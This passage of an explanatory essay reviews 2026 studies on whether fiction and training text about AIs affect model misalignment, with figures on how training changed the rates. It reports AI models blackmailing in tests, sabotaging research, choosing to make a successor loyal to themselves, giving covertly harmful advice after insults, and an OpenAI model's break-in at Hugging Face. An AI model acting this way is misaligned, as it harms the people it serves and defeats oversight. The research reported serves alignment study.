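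The technical account is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AIs from science fiction. They think its safety training, which was mostly ordinary chats, hadn't prepared it to act on its own in an office, so it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if training had tied safe behaviour to the name Claude, whatever the source of the bad behaviour.

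Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the model's expectations by training it on AI-written stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on about 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of a word) significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In smaller models trained on constitutional documents, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

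These results show that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem, because the company added text without removing any. It also got a large improvement without stories, by training on about three million tokens of conversations in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to people with ethical dilemmas.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version of the technical account, says that neither Haiku 4.5 nor any later Claude model has blackmailed anyone in this test. This result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 because, according to the technical account, Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5, which had the same training, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

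### Changing the library

To find out how examples of AIs misbehaving affect a model, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four otherwise similar models on different text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. One got ordinary web text. Another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs misbehave in the documents given to one model and behave well in those given to the other.

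The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. In one, based on the passage in *AI 2027* about Agent-4 and Agent-5, the choice was whether to make the model's successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself. The artificial documents covered only some of these situations, so that the researchers could see whether any effect carried over to the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

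| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents (%) | Other situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data improved the model's behaviour, so what people write about AI seems to affect how a model acts. But the filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the documents in the main training set, including news, research and fiction, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from novels. Adding examples of AI behaving badly did little harm, and made no difference in situations the documents didn't cover. Adding examples of AI behaving well helped far more than removing the discussion did.

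The differences shrank but didn't disappear after the researchers trained the models to be helpful and safe assistants. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 34 per cent. The model that had read extra accounts of misbehaving AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. It may have learned to recognise bad behaviour well enough for the later training to suppress it. If that is right, removing all such accounts from the training data could backfire. Many of the helpful documents also describe an AI considering the wrong action before rejecting it.

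In a separate trial, Tice and colleagues tested fiction by adding 5,219 rewritten classics, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and separately 28,872 new stories about a virtuous entity. Both worked much less well than the documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, possibly because most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, or because the successful documents closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with larger models and with stories that narrate the AI's reasoning, so the fictional form may matter less than what the story spells out.

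All of this evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could not repeat the runs because training was too expensive. The best time to add the text is also unsettled. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it near the end of the first stage of training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which added reflections in the voice of a well-behaved assistant, found that starting at the beginning worked better.

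### Which characters rub off

Models can pick up habits from stories that contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until someone insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the conversations with insults.

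In another experiment, helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. The model copied the talk about bees more often. In a test using the same method, it also copied people from elite universities more than people from less famous ones.

If this holds for novels, Skynet may be a fairly harmless influence because it is nothing like a polite assistant. HAL would be a worse one because he is courteous and useful before he starts killing the crew. This is a guess, since the experiment used very short artificial stories with hardly any plot and gave them to an already trained model in concentrated form. In a company's training data, any one novel would be mixed with billions of other pages.

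Later training may also override what a model learned from earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model could still recite the charter and said it preferred it.

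These were rule documents, not fiction, and Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better methods. Even so, the result makes it hard to blame novels for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's training had already reinforced similar behaviour, which would be enough to explain the break-in even if the model had never read about Skynet. Training the model on stories about honest machines might not have prevented it.
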